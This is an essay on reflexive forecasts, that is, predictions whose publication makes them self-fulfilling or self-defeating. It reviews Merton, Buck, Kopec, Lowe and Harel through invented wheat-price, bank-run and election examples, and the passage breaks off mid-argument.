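# When a forecast can affect its own truth: publicity, credibility and responsive agents

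## What it means for a forecast to affect its own truth

A forecast is reflexive when making it known changes whether it comes true or how likely it is to do so. The usual example in the philosophical literature is a hypothetical but realistic case that Roger Buck, a philosopher of science, set out in 1963. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel 2026) still begins with it. An agricultural economist forecasts an oversupply of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. The growers hear the forecast and believe it, and so many of them turn land over to other uses that the glut never comes. The price may even rise a little. The economist may have reasoned well from the acreage at the time, but the forecast failed because the growers believed it and acted on it.

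The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes the opposite case, in which a false rumour makes itself true. His story is also invented, though he meant it to represent what happened to hundreds of American banks in the 1930s. One Wednesday in 1932, Cartwright Millingville, president of the Last National Bank, finds his lobby full of men from the steel plant and the mattress factory, who are not usually paid until Saturday. A rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent. In fact it is solvent, with a large part of its resources liquid, and Merton stipulates that it would have survived for many years. But enough depositors believe the rumour and want their money at once. The queues grow through Thursday, and the bank fails.

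The growers and the depositors both respond to bad news by trying to protect themselves. When many growers plant less wheat, the glut shrinks, but when many depositors withdraw their money, the bank comes closer to collapse. To tell whether a warning will help cause or prevent what it predicts, one therefore has to know how the outcome depends on what people do, as well as how the warning is worded and how much alarm it causes.

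### The Thomas theorem and Merton's definition

Merton built his essay on a sentence from a 1928 book by W. I. Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in ..." Sociologists call it the Thomas theorem, although it is not a mathematical theorem. To define a situation is to decide what is going on, for instance that a bank is unsound. Merton took the sentence to mean that people respond to the objective features of a situation and also, at times mainly, to the meaning it has for them. Once they have decided on a meaning, it determines what they do and some of the consequences.

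False beliefs often have real effects without becoming true. A man who believes that his cellar is haunted will keep his coal somewhere else, but the cellar is still not haunted. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a handbook chapter that tries to define the concept, treats this point as a truism. He argues that for a prophecy to fulfil itself, the belief must have consequences that bring reality into line with it.

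Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that evokes "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true". Both parts are necessary. If the bank had already been insolvent on Wednesday morning, the rumour would have been accurate and the queue would only have confirmed it. If the bank had been sound and had survived the queue, the rumour would have been an ordinary mistake. Merton thought the pattern was common. One of his examples is a student who is so sure of failing an examination that he worries instead of studying, and fails. Another is two governments that believe war between them is inevitable and arm against each other until the belief helps to cause a war.

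The rumour at the bank was strictly a claim about the present rather than a forecast. Merton did not distinguish the two, but the difference matters little for his purpose, because the depositors acted on the rumour's implication that their money would soon be gone.

A self-fulfilling prophecy looks like foresight afterwards. Merton wrote of "a reign of error", since the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right from the start. In the wheat case, the forecast defeats itself and the economist looks incompetent. In *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper “Reflexive Predictions”* (1963), the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum called these two effects spurious confirmation and spurious disconfirmation. Either can mislead anyone who sees only the outcome.

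Merton had written about self-defeating predictions before self-fulfilling ones. In a 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of social action, he remarked that public predictions about society often fail because "the prediction has become a new element in the concrete situation" and so tends to change the course of events. His only example was Marx's prediction that wealth would concentrate and the masses grow more miserable, which in Merton's view influenced the process it described. Brandmayr (2023), in *The Political Flexibility of the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, contrasts Merton's uses of the two ideas. In 1936 the person making the prediction is a social scientist or a planner, and the effect is a reason to be sceptical of planning. In 1948 ordinary people hold the false belief, and the idea is hopeful, because a vicious circle that began with a belief can end when institutions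 change and people give the belief up.

In 1948 Merton discussed the self-defeating prophecy only in a footnote, where he called it "suicidal" and important but did not pursue it. Biggs also leaves it out, for lack of space, but notes that it has received little attention. This is an awkward gap for anyone interested in forecasting, because many forecasts are warnings, and the people who issue them would be glad to see them proved wrong.

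The philosopher Karl Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for both directions, after the king of Thebes who fulfilled an oracle by trying to escape it. Biggs lists the phrase as another label for the self-fulfilling prophecy, but Popper's own definition, quoted in Lowe (2018), *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, is wider and includes any influence of a prediction on the predicted event.

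### Biggs's causal sequence

Biggs breaks the self-fulfilling prophecy into steps. X and Y are people, groups or institutions, p is some property, and b is some behaviour:

1. X believes that Y is p.
2. X therefore does b.
3. Because X does b, Y becomes p.

In his illustration, X is a teacher, Y is a student and p is great academic ability. The behaviour b is whatever the teacher does differently because of the belief, perhaps teaching better or showing more warmth, that raises the student's achievement. The change in step 3 has to be real. If the teacher only starts to see the same mediocre essays as brilliant, that is confirmation bias, not a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the bank example there are many Xs, and the first two steps repeat. One depositor believes the rumour and withdraws, the withdrawal makes the next depositor more likely to believe it, and so on until the bank fails.

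Writing out the steps lets us check them one at a time, and Merton's main subject, racial discrimination in the United States, shows why this is useful. White trade unionists defended excluding Black workers from their unions by saying that Black workers were strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of unemployed Black workers, barred from the unions, did take jobs with employers whose regular workers were on strike. Merton argued that the exclusion had produced the strikebreaking, and his evidence was that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where the unions had since admitted Black workers. This is decent evidence for step 3, but it doesn't address step 2, the claim that the unionists excluded people because of what they believed about them.

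Biggs doubts Merton's parallel claim that white Americans denied Black Americans a proper education because they thought them intellectually inferior. He suspects that the belief was more a rationalisation for hatred and fear. To test the claim, he imagines the belief changed and everything else left the same, and asks whether whites would then have paid for equal schools. If not, the belief did not cause the outcome, however well the two matched. The same test applies to the invented growers. If they were giving up wheat anyway because fertiliser had become too expensive, the economist's forecast would still have failed, but not because it was published. Philosophers have turned this sort of comparison into formal definitions, which differ on, among other things, whether anybody needs to believe the prediction.

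Biggs then adds a requirement that he finds implicit in Merton: at least some of the people involved must mistake the cause. They suppose that the belief reflected how things already were, so that the student did well because he was able and the teacher had noticed. Biggs calls this supposed sequence "inductively derived prophecy". The mistake is reasonable because the supposed sequence is often the true one. Some students are able, and some banks that fail were insolvent before anyone queued to withdraw their money. The two sequences would lead to different outcomes if the teacher wrongly thought the student mediocre, since an able student would still do well but one whose results depended on the teacher's belief would do badly.

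This further requirement is meant to exclude conventions. British drivers keep to the left because each expects the others to, so the expectation comes true every day. Something like the three steps is present, although Biggs notes that it is hard to say how many drivers would have to change their minds at once to reverse the convention. But drivers do not make the required mistake. They know that they keep left only because everyone else in Britain does, and they readily understand that the rule reverses in France.

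How much the mistake matters depends on what the concept is for. Biggs needs it because he is interested in social pathologies that rest on a misunderstanding. It seems unnecessary for someone deciding whether to publish a forecast. A depositor might know that the Last National was sound on Tuesday, see the queue on Wednesday, and understand what the queue will do to the bank. This depositor has every reason to join the queue, and a run made up entirely of such people would ruin the bank just as Merton's run did. Biggs relaxes the requirement a little for social theories. He allows that believers in Marxism, who might bring about the revolution it predicts, could be partly aware of their own role. A self-fulfilling forecast is therefore one that its own publication makes true or more probable, whether or not the audience understands how. The misunderstanding matters more afterwards, when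 people decide whom to trust next time.

Biggs also departs from Merton over the word "false". Suppose that police believe an unruly crowd is violent and attack it indiscriminately, and the crowd fights back. The police's belief was false at the outset only if the crowd was inherently peaceable, and it is not clear that a crowd has an inherent character of this kind. It is easier to say that the crowd would have dispersed without violence if the police had shown restraint. Biggs therefore writes of "false or arbitrary" beliefs, and by "arbitrary" he means that a different belief would have created a different reality.

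The amendment suits forecasts even better than it suits beliefs about crowds. When the economist publishes, the next harvest does not yet exist, and it may still be open whether there will be too much wheat. Suppose, continuing the invented case, that publication lowers the chance of a glut from one in two to one in ten. The forecast has then reduced its own chance of coming true, though nobody could have called it false on the day it appeared.

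### Three conditions and three verdicts

A forecast can affect its own truth only if people learn of it, believe it, and can change the outcome. If the economist keeps the forecast private, or the growers read it but don't believe it, they plant what they were going to plant anyway. Merton made the point about belief when discussing Richard Nixon, who in his 1971 budget message counted on his optimistic economic forecast becoming "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Brandmayr quotes Merton's later comment that, other special conditions aside, the prophecies of public figures fulfil themselves only when the prophet "has acquired widespread credibility". If the forecast reaches only a few bakers, they may believe it without altering the harvest.

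Predictions of when Halley's comet will return fail only the last condition. People can know and believe them, but the orbit stays the same. Merton concluded from the contrast that predictions shape their own outcomes only in human affairs. Harel thinks this is slightly too narrow. On his account, the effect requires agents who form a belief because of the prediction and change their behaviour to get what they want. These agents have been human so far, but they need not be. The term *responsive agents* covers any agents in this role, whether people, organisations or machines.

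All three conditions come in degrees, and meeting them does not determine whether a forecast makes itself true or false. The wheat forecast is self-defeating and the bank rumour is self-fulfilling, though both meet the conditions fully. A forecast is *merely influential* if it changes what people do but not whether it comes true. If one grower in fifty switches crops, that grower's income may change a good deal, but the glut still happens.

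Lowe uses an example to show how easily influence can be confused with self-fulfilment. In 1981 Marwell and Ames tested a strong form of the free-rider hypothesis, which predicts that people will contribute nothing to a good that everyone shares. Their subjects usually contributed between 40 and 60 percent of their resources, but economics graduate students contributed about 20 percent. Some social scientists have taken this result, and later ones like it, as a sign that economics teaches people to behave as economists predict. Others suspect that selfish people are drawn to the subject. To isolate the issue, Lowe imagines a cleaner experiment in which the researchers tell only some of the participants what the hypothesis predicts. Those participants contribute 20 percent, and the rest contribute about 50.

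The prediction moved people's contributions much closer to zero, but it is still false because it predicted a total of exactly zero. Lowe concedes that telling people may have raised the chance of a zero total, though only from vanishingly small to marginally less so. By the definitions above, the prediction is merely influential, or close enough that the difference doesn't matter in practice. Lowe is therefore dissatisfied with definitions that depend on literal truth, since they give almost no weight to an effect that social scientists find striking. The effect is striking, as he says, but whether a forecast brought about its own truth depends on exactly what it predicted. Suppose that the two groups were the same size and that the researchers had predicted average contributions below 40 percent, with the same effect on those who were told. The average would then have been 35 percent instead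 of 50, and the prediction would have made itself true.

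## Comparing the outcome with and without the forecast

To judge whether a forecast affected its own truth, we need to know exactly what it predicted, the rule for deciding whether it came true (its *resolution rule*), and what would have happened if nobody had published it. The resolution rule is best fixed before the outcome is known, because whether the forecast came true can depend on which rule is used.

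Suppose wheat sold for 200 a tonne last year. The economist expects a large harvest and forecasts a price of 160. If the economist told nobody, the growers would plant what they had intended and the price would be 160, as forecast. But the economist publishes the forecast, some growers switch to other crops, and the price is 184.

If the forecast counted as true only when the price was within 10 of 160, it defeated itself, because publishing it made it false when it would otherwise have been true. Suppose instead that the economist had forecast only a price below last year's 200, and that the growers had reacted in the same way. The forecast would have been true with or without publication, because 160 and 184 are both below 200. Publication would still have changed the price by 24 a tonne, which matters a good deal to a grower, but under this rule the forecast would have been only influential.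 An economist who leaves the rule vague until after the harvest can more or less choose between the two verdicts.

Leaving chance aside for now, there are four possible combinations:

| Unpublished, the forecast would have been | Published, it is | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| false | true | self-fulfilling |
| true | false | self-defeating |
| true | true | merely influential, if people acted on it |
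| false | false | merely influential, if people acted on it |

Police forecasts show how much can depend on what the rule measures. Since 2011 many American cities have adopted software that predicts where and when crime will be high. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, describe the usual criticism of it. The police send extra patrols to the places it picks out, and the extra officers record crimes that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Under a rule based on recorded crime, the forecast may have made itself true. But King and Mertens note that the underlying amount of crime need not have changed, so under a rule that somehow counted every offence, the forecast might turn out to be merely influential, or even self-defeating if the patrols deterred enough people. A police department with only its own records would see a successful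 forecast in all of these cases.

### Published or private

Every verdict in the table compares something that happened with something that didn't. Buck made this kind of comparison the first part of his 1963 definition. As Harel quotes the definition, a prediction is reflexive if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. Its truth-value, meaning whether it is true or false, would have been different if its "dissemination status" had been different. Buck has in mind whether the prediction is public or private.
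2. The people involved would not hold the beliefs that lead them to act as they do if the prediction had a different status.
3. They believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
4. Something about the prediction's status, or about the effects of that status, was abnormal or at least unexpected.

Buck considered comparing two dates but rejected the idea because he could find no clear meaning in saying that one prediction of one event is true at one time and false at another. The forecast of 160 is about a single harvest, which has a single price.

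Buck's wording also covers unpublished forecasts. If the economist keeps the wheat forecast private, the price is 160 and the forecast is true, but only because the growers never saw it, so Buck would count it as reflexive. This wording suits a forecaster who is still deciding whether to publish and must estimate both outcomes, since neither has happened yet.

The fourth condition is odd, but a case can be made for it. Grünbaum agreed, in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper “Reflexive Predictions”*, that we call a prediction reflexive only when something has disturbed a tacit background of normal conditions. Suppose a railway company announces that a train will leave at 8.15, and the driver and passengers turn up because they have read the timetable. Without the announcement there would have been no train at 8.15. The first three conditions seem to hold, yet hardly anyone would call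 a timetable a self-fulfilling prophecy. The fourth condition excludes it because everything went as everyone expected.

Buck's requirement that something be abnormal or unexpected excludes too much. Suppose a radio station warns every morning of a traffic jam on the ring road, and drivers avoid the road so reliably that the jam never forms. The broadcast makes the warning false every day. Once the station and the drivers are used to this, nothing about it is abnormal or unexpected, so by Buck's definition the warning is no longer reflexive. The condition also allows the person surprised to be the predictor, whoever calls the prediction reflexive, or someone whose attention that person draws to it. Two observers could therefore agree about everything that happened on the road and still disagree about whether the warning was reflexive. The condition does not help a forecaster who wants to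 know what publication will do, and the later definitions leave it out.

The philosopher George Romanos criticised Buck's account in 1973 and proposed a shorter one, in which a prediction is reflexive exactly when its "formulation/dissemination style" is "a causal factor" in whether it proves true or false. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, explains that the formulation style is how someone makes the prediction, for instance in spoken English, in written Japanese or silently in the mind. The dissemination style is how the prediction spreads, for instance by network television or word of mouth.

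Vetterling (1976), in *More on Reflexive Predictions*, called Romanos's definition the most acceptable one, according to Harel, but she kept only the part about dissemination. Taken strictly, her version leaves out the effect of wording. Growers who skim past "a decline of one fifth in the seasonal average" might well act on "wheat will sell for 160", though both phrases appear in the same bulletin and reach the same people. Kopec also drops the word "formulation", but he intends "mode of dissemination" to cover what matters in both formulation and dissemination.

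Kopec can do this because he treats a prediction as an abstract claim that people can express in many ways. In one of his examples, a school places a new pupil in the reading group for poor performers. To anyone who knows what the group is for, the school has predicted that the pupil will perform poorly, though nobody has said so. This makes it harder to define the case in which the forecast is not published. If the invented economist withholds the bulletin but advises the local co-operative to build extra grain stores, growers who notice the building work may draw the same conclusion. The comparison should then be with a case in which they get no such hint.

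Romanos, Vetterling and Kopec all leave out Buck's conditions about belief, and Harel gives two examples to show that this makes their accounts too broad. In the first, a scientist predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear in some period. The prediction would have been slightly too high, but newspaper editors report on it because they expect it to interest their readers, and their reports bring the total up to the predicted number. The editors neither believed nor disbelieved the prediction, and they need not even have understood it. In the second example, a scholar predicts how many papers will appear in the open journals of scientometrics, the study of scientific publishing, and publishes the prediction in one of those journals. The prediction comes true, but the total would have been one short without the paper containing it.

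Harel wants a definition about agents reacting to what a prediction says, so he excludes these cases. He concedes that they don't refute the wider definition, though he suspects the second may make its supporters uneasy. For judging a particular forecast, I think the comparison gives the right answer in both cases, because publication changed the result and a scholar who had bet on the total would want to know that. Both are exceptions to the rule that a forecast needs believers to affect the outcome, but such exceptions arise only where the forecast or the reporting of it is among the things counted. This is rare, and easy to spot from the resolution rule.

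### Events that would have happened anyway

Romanos's phrase "a causal factor" is loose, and Kopec examines how Romanos explains it. When a scientist predicts an event that her theory implies will occur, Romanos suggests that the prediction is self-fulfilling if and only if some other well-accepted or likely theory implies that disseminating the prediction was sufficient, in the circumstances, to bring the event about. One of the two mistakes Kopec finds here is that Romanos makes reflexivity depend on which theories people accept. Those theories bear only on whether people can know that a prediction is reflexive.

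The other mistake is to conclude that a forecast made itself true because it was sufficient to bring about the event. An event can have two causes, each sufficient to produce it alone, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. Suppose that Merton's bank really is unsound and will close on Friday when a large borrower defaults. On Wednesday a newspaper forecasts that the bank will fail within the month, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank closes on Thursday. The forecast was sufficient to ruin the bank, but it did not make itself true, because the bank would have failed within the month anyway. It was merely influential, since it changed when the bank failed and perhaps which depositors lost their money. If the newspaper had forecast a failure by Thursday night, the forecast would have made itself true, because without the run the bank would still have been open then.

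Kopec therefore builds the comparison into the definition. A prediction is *strongly reflexive* if and only if its mode of dissemination is sufficient to change its truth-value from what it would have been without dissemination. This definition is easy to apply to both versions of the wheat forecast because the invented prices are certain. Real prices are uncertain, and Kopec thinks this makes the strong definition unlikely to fit any prediction in the social sciences.

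### When chance plays a part

In his example, Smith and Jones are running for US president, and an analyst with a large amount of unpublished polling data concludes that Jones will win. Among decided voters who will turn out, Smith is in fact nine votes ahead. Only ten voters are undecided, and each will toss a coin and vote for Smith on heads and Jones on tails. If the analyst announces the forecast on television, 18 people who had not intended to vote will turn out for Jones. The announcement affects nobody else.

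If the analyst keeps quiet, Jones can win only if all ten coins come up tails, which gives him a one-vote majority. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024, so Smith's chance of winning is above 99.9 percent. If the analyst goes on television, the 18 new votes turn Smith's lead of nine into a lead of nine for Jones. Smith can now win only if all ten coins come up heads, so Jones's chance of winning is above 99.9 percent.

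The broadcast almost reversed the odds, but the forecast is not strongly reflexive. Jones had a tiny chance of winning without the broadcast and a tiny chance of losing despite it, so the broadcast was not sufficient to switch the result. Kopec concludes that the definition has to allow for changes in probability. A prediction is *weakly reflexive* if and only if the way it is disseminated is sufficient to change the probability of the predicted event from what it would have been without dissemination. The prediction is weakly self-fulfilling if the probability rises and weakly self-frustrating (Kopec's term for self-defeating) if it falls.

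The word "weakly" is a little unfortunate, since it covers effects of any size. Kopec says the election forecast has a very strong tendency to fulfil itself, though it counts only as weakly reflexive. Strongly reflexive predictions are the subset of weakly reflexive ones in which chance plays no part.

The strong definition is still of some use after the event. Before the vote we have only the probabilities, but once the ten coins have landed, we can ask whether Jones would have won without the broadcast if they had landed the same way. Ten coins can land in 1,024 equally likely ways, and the broadcast changes the winner in 1,022 of them. If all ten land tails, Jones would have won anyway, and the forecast of his victory was merely influential. If all ten land heads, Smith wins by a single vote in spite of the broadcast. This comparison assumes that the coins would have landed the same way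 with or without the broadcast, and someone who thinks coin tosses are truly random may not accept that.

Probability also complicates the wheat example. Suppose the weather has a one in four chance of raising the price by 20, a one in four chance of lowering it by 20, and otherwise leaves it alone. The price is then 140, 160 or 180 without publication, and 164, 184 or 204 with it. Under the rule "within 10 of 160", publication reduces the forecast's chance of coming true from one in two to one in four, because only 164 now falls inside the range. Under the rule "below 200", the forecast is certain to come true without publication but has only a three in four chance with it. It therefore partly defeats itself, whereas when the prices were certain, publication changed the price but the forecast still came true.

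A forecast that many people act on is likely to shift the odds of what it predicts, if only slightly, and on Kopec's definition any shift is enough to stop it from being merely influential. That would leave the category of merely influential forecasts nearly empty. It is more sensible to treat a forecast as merely influential when the shift is too small to affect any decision that depends on the forecast. Where to draw that line is a matter of judgement, and someone who insures harvests would probably draw it lower than someone who follows wheat prices out of general interest.

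Kopec does not count statements about probability as predictions, such as "there is a 90 percent chance that X will win", but he notes that publishing one could move the true chance closer to 90 percent or further from it. Assessing such a forecast therefore requires comparing X's chance of winning with and without publication, and also comparing the published figure with X's chance after people have read it.

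### Closeness instead of truth

Lowe thinks both of Kopec's definitions use the wrong criterion. He again uses the free-rider prediction of zero contributions as his case. Marwell and Ames's economics students came closer to zero than other people did. The prediction fails the strong definition because it was false, and it barely meets the weak one because a total of zero was almost impossible with or without publication. Yet many social scientists regard this as a model case of a theory that makes itself true.

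Lowe proposes measuring how closely the world fits the prediction instead of whether the prediction is true. He borrows the term *conformation* from the philosopher Helen Longino, who uses it for a family of relations that includes truth, similarity and fit, most of which come in degrees. On this account, a piece of science is self-fulfilling if its use has helped cause a closer fit between it and the world than there would otherwise have been. In a later book, which Harel quotes, Lowe adds that the fit must improve through actions that respond to the content of the science. This requirement excludes the cases of Harel's newspaper editors and his scientometrics scholar.

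By this measure, in Lowe's cleaner imagined experiment, the distance from the predicted zero shrinks from 50 points to 20 among the people who know the prediction. If they are half of the participants, the distance for the whole group shrinks from 50 to 35. The effect is large in both cases, which agrees with the social scientists' impression, but its size depends on whose behaviour the prediction was about.

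For numerical forecasts, measuring the distance between forecast and outcome is a useful addition to the verdict. Without the forecast, the wheat price would have matched it exactly, and it is now 24 away. We can say this without choosing between "within 10 of 160" and "below 200". Lowe's account covers only self-fulfilling cases, and Harel doubts that it can simply be reversed to cover self-defeating ones. The reversal seems harmless for a single price, since the distance just grows. It is harder when a forecast has several parts. If publication brings the acreage closer to the forecast and the price further from it, we need a way to weigh one against the other. Lowe does not say how to do that, or how much closer the fit must become before a forecast counts as self-fulfilling.

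Closeness cannot replace the resolution rule, however. A grower whose contract pays out if the price is below 200 gains nothing from knowing that the price came closer to 160. Lowe's complaint is also mostly about a claim by the organisational scholars Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton that economic theory in general teaches people to be self-interested, rather than about forecasts. He points out that nobody has identified a statement there that could come out true or false, whereas a forecast with a date and a resolution rule can.

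The actual experiment is also weak evidence of how much the theory changed anyone, because it compared economics students with other people rather than with the same students had they not studied economics. Lowe cites two studies on each side of the resulting dispute over whether selection or training explains the difference.

### Using earlier forecasts as the comparison

Once a forecast is published, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Harel argues that a definition of reflexive predictions that depends on that outcome therefore gives scientists no empirical way to identify them. He relies instead on a comparison between two dates.

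Buck had rejected comparisons over time because one prediction of one event cannot change its truth-value. Harel agrees, but he separates a theory from the predictions that people deduce from it. A theory can give a true prediction of rain on Sunday and a false prediction of rain on Monday. He therefore calls the theory self-defeating, in relation to particular predictions and a particular group of agents, when four conditions hold:

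1. The theory's earlier prediction of some quantity was true, and its later prediction of the same quantity is false.
2. At the later date the agents believe the later prediction.
3. This belief explains how they react.
4. Their reaction is causally sufficient to make the later prediction false.

In Harel's version of the wheat case, an economist tests a theory in private and finds that its price predictions are correct. After the economist publishes the theory, the growers believe it and plant less, and the next prediction fails. A self-fulfilling theory does the reverse, predicting wrongly in private and correctly once people believe it.

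The second condition is an improvement in one respect because, as Harel points out, a forecast can be public for a long time before anyone trusts it. If growers ignore the economist's bulletin all winter and start to believe it in spring, their planting will change although the forecast was public throughout. Comparing believed with disbelieved would detect this change of mind, but comparing public with private would not.

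The earlier predictions are also useful evidence, which Harel describes as a sanity check for a scientist who suspects that people's reactions spoiled a prediction. The suspicion looks weaker if the theory was already failing before anyone had heard of it, and somewhat stronger if the theory had been doing well. The check requires an earlier prediction of the same quantity, so it can't help with a first attempt to forecast something.

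A before-and-after comparison also cannot show that the reaction made the forecast fail, because other things change between the two dates. In a variation of the invented case, a large exporting country bans wheat sales in the year when the economist first publishes. The ban alone would have pushed the price to 180, and the growers' switch to other crops alone would have pushed it to 184. All four of Harel's conditions hold: the theory used to be right, the growers believed the new forecast, the belief explains what they did, and what they did was enough to move the price more than 10 away from 160. But the forecast would have failed even if the economist had not published it. Harel's fourth condition therefore allows overdetermination, as Romanos's definition did, because both require only that a cause be sufficient.

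Harel is right that anyone with the data can check his first condition, and that no one can check a counterfactual as directly. But his third and fourth conditions are causal claims, and it is hard to see how to support them without some view of what the price would have been if the growers had planted as usual. His definition therefore still depends on a comparison that no one can observe. The temporal comparison is one way to estimate that price, and the estimate is good when little else has changed and poor when a lot has.

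Where possible, an experiment would do better. The economist could send the bulletin to half of the growers, chosen at random, and compare what the two halves plant. An export ban or a rise in the cost of fertiliser should then affect both halves about equally. This would measure the effect on planting, as long as the growers did not pass the bulletin on to each other. It would not directly measure the effect on the price, because all the growers sell into one market at the same price. The economist would still need a model of how the price responds to the size of the harvest. If that model put the price without publication at 160, with a margin of error of 15, the economist could not be sure that it met the rule "within 10 of 160", but could safely say that it met the rule "below 200".

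## Who hears the forecast and who believes it

In the invented wheat case, suppose 60 percent of the growers hear the economist's forecast of 160 a tonne, and half of those believe it. Then 30 percent of all the growers might act on it. As a first estimate, the other 70 percent will plant what they had planned, either because they didn't hear the forecast or because they didn't believe it.

"Half" here means half of the growers who heard the forecast. If the economist instead surveys all the growers and finds that half of them trust the bulletin, multiplying that half by the share who heard the forecast gives the wrong answer, because people tend to read sources they trust. Suppose that 80 percent of the growers who trust the bulletin read it and 40 percent of the others do. The forecast still reaches 60 percent of all growers, but 40 percent both hear and believe it, whereas multiplying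 would give 30 percent.

How many of the people who hear a forecast believe it can decide whether it comes true. In the earlier calculation, publication raised the price from 160 to 184. Suppose this happened because 30 percent of the growers switched crops, and every grower has the same effect on the price. Each 1 percent of growers who switch then adds 0.8 to the price, so the price stays within 10 of 160, and the forecast comes true, only if no more than 12.5 percent switch. If 60 percent hear the forecast and everyone who believes it switches, the forecast defeats itself when half of those who hear it believe it (30 percent of all growers) and comes true when a fifth do (12 percent).

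### Private forecasts and small audiences

Buck's definition of a reflexive prediction compares a public prediction with a private one. Harel explains "private" both as "not published" and as unknown to the agents who matter. These usually amount to the same thing, but an unpublished forecast can still reach an agent who matters. Suppose the economist sends the wheat forecast only to the minister of agriculture, in a confidential memo, and the minister pays growers to leave land fallow. Conversely, a forecast can be published in a journal that no grower or official reads. For judging reflexivity, a forecast is public to the extent that it reaches people whose actions could affect the outcome.

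Harel allows the set of relevant agents to contain a single person, and one of his examples comes close to this. A physicist predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and judges, correctly, that no existing technology can stop it. Most of the world believes the prediction. One engineer responds by inventing a device that prevents the collision. Knowing how many people believed the physicist would barely help anyone judge whether the prediction would fail.

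A forecaster can also be the only audience for a forecast. Suppose the economist manages the state grain reserve, expects the price to fall, tells nobody, and buys wheat all summer to support the market. The purchases hold the price up. The forecast's effect is the difference between this summer and one in which the economist never made the forecast, or made it and ignored it. Comparing a published forecast with an unpublished one would not show this effect, because the forecast is never published. Trading firms and finance ministries make many forecasts for their own use, and a teacher who privately expects a pupil to do well, and teaches accordingly, is in a similar position. Forecasters who want to avoid influencing the outcome sometimes arrange for nobody to read their forecast beforehand, but this works only if they also avoid acting on it themselves.

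Keeping a number secret may not be enough either. Harel points out that people can sometimes deduce a prediction from a theory. If a scientist publishes the theory that all Sundays are rainy, anyone who believes it can predict rain next Sunday without help. Likewise, if the economist has published the method and the acreage figures are available, a grower can calculate the figure of 160.

The audience that affects a forecast's truth need not include whatever the forecast is about. Harel cites the snow leopard, which many scientists some decades ago expected to go extinct soon. Governments and conservation organisations responded, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature stopped classing the species as endangered. Harel regards this as a clear case of a prediction that defeated itself. The example illustrates well who can be an audience, but it is weaker as proof that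 the prediction defeated itself, since a species can change category because of better counts as well as better protection.

### When everyone has to know that everyone knows

People respond to many forecasts individually. A gardener who believes a forecast of frost will cover the plants whether or not the neighbours have heard it. Merton's depositors also have reason to care whether others believe the forecast that their bank will fail, because each one's money is safe as long as the others leave theirs in the bank.

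Suppose that every depositor receives the rumour about the bank in a private letter, without knowing that the others have received one too. Each may reason that one withdrawal will not hurt the bank and that nobody else has cause to hurry. If the local newspaper instead prints the rumour on its front page, every depositor also knows that the others have read it. Game theorists call something *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A depositor hardly needs to reason past the second step before deciding to withdraw. The newspaper could therefore start a run even if few of its readers believed the rumour, because a depositor who is certain that the bank is sound still has to guess how many others doubt it.

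Knowing what others know has the opposite effect on the growers. Suppose a grower needs 170 a tonne to break even. If she believes the forecast of 160 and ignores how other growers will respond, she switches to another crop. If she knows all the growers have read the same bulletin, and expects 30 percent of them to switch, she should expect a price of about 184 and keep growing wheat. The more growers reason this way, the fewer will switch, and the closer the price will be to the original forecast.

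Common knowledge therefore matters when each person's best choice depends on how many others act. It strengthens the reaction when people have more reason to react if others do, as in a bank run, and weakens it when they have less reason, as in the wheat market. A forecaster can't tell these cases apart just by knowing how many people heard the forecast. It also helps to know whether they heard it together, for instance at a growers' meeting, or separately.

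### Credited and discredited forecasts

Harel calls a prediction credited when the relevant agents believe it is correct and discredited when they believe it is incorrect. In his view, their belief matters more than whether anyone has published the prediction. Belief can grow or shrink while publicity stays the same. It grew among the growers who came to trust the bulletin only in spring. Suppose that after the price reaches 184 the growers decide the economist is incompetent. The next year they read the bulletin but plant as usual, and the new forecast comes true because nobody believed it. Some of them may then start to trust the economist again, which would put the following forecast at risk.

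Whether people believe a forecast does not depend only on its accuracy. In *Self-Fulfilling Science* (2021), Lowe attributes the influence of scientific theories to the authority of science. People treat science as the best judge of what is true, so it shapes their beliefs and through them their actions, though he adds that this authority is limited and disputed. He also retells an older story from the *Arabian Nights*, in which a poor man dreams of finding a fortune in Cairo, goes there, and ends up in jail. The jailor mocks him and says that he himself often dreams of a buried treasure but is too wise to act on it. The prisoner recognises the place as his own courtyard, goes home and digs up the treasure. The jailor had known of the dream for much longer but did not believe it enough to look for the treasure.

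*Performative Power in Science* examines this unevenness in scientific predictions, models and classifications that alter what they represent, which philosophers call performative. Predictions of the same type can differ greatly in their influence, and the paper warns that some of this influence is out of line with the scientific credentials behind it. It suggests that we may sometimes want more performative effects rather than fewer to break up such concentrations of power, presumably because rival predictions would then have some influence too.

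A forecast may have no effect even when people believe it. *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, by Ortmann, draws on J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts, which separates what a speaker does in saying something from the effects of saying it. An epidemiologist who states that the reproduction number of a disease is above 1, so that each infected person infects more than one other on average, may be warning politicians, submitting a claim for peer review, or reassuring colleagues about a model. Listeners can recognise the assertion for what it is, and it can still change nothing because they don't believe it or think it irrelevant. The two problems call for different remedies. A grower who distrusts the economist may want to see past forecasts, but one who thinks a national average is irrelevant to her farm needs a forecast of local prices.

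### Acting on a forecast without believing it

Harel's account has two distinct requirements, that the agents respond to the content of the prediction and that they believe it. The newspaper editors in his earlier example need not do either, since they may have run the story only because the scientist was famous or the subject was fashionable. With different starting figures, the same editors make an otherwise exactly correct prediction wrong.

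The requirement about content is a sensible way to mark off these cases, but the one about belief is harder to defend. Harel himself notes that Lowe, in *Self-Fulfilling Science*, does not think belief is necessary and gives two examples. Lowe admits that these are not typical of how self-fulfilment works, but more ordinary cases are easy to find.

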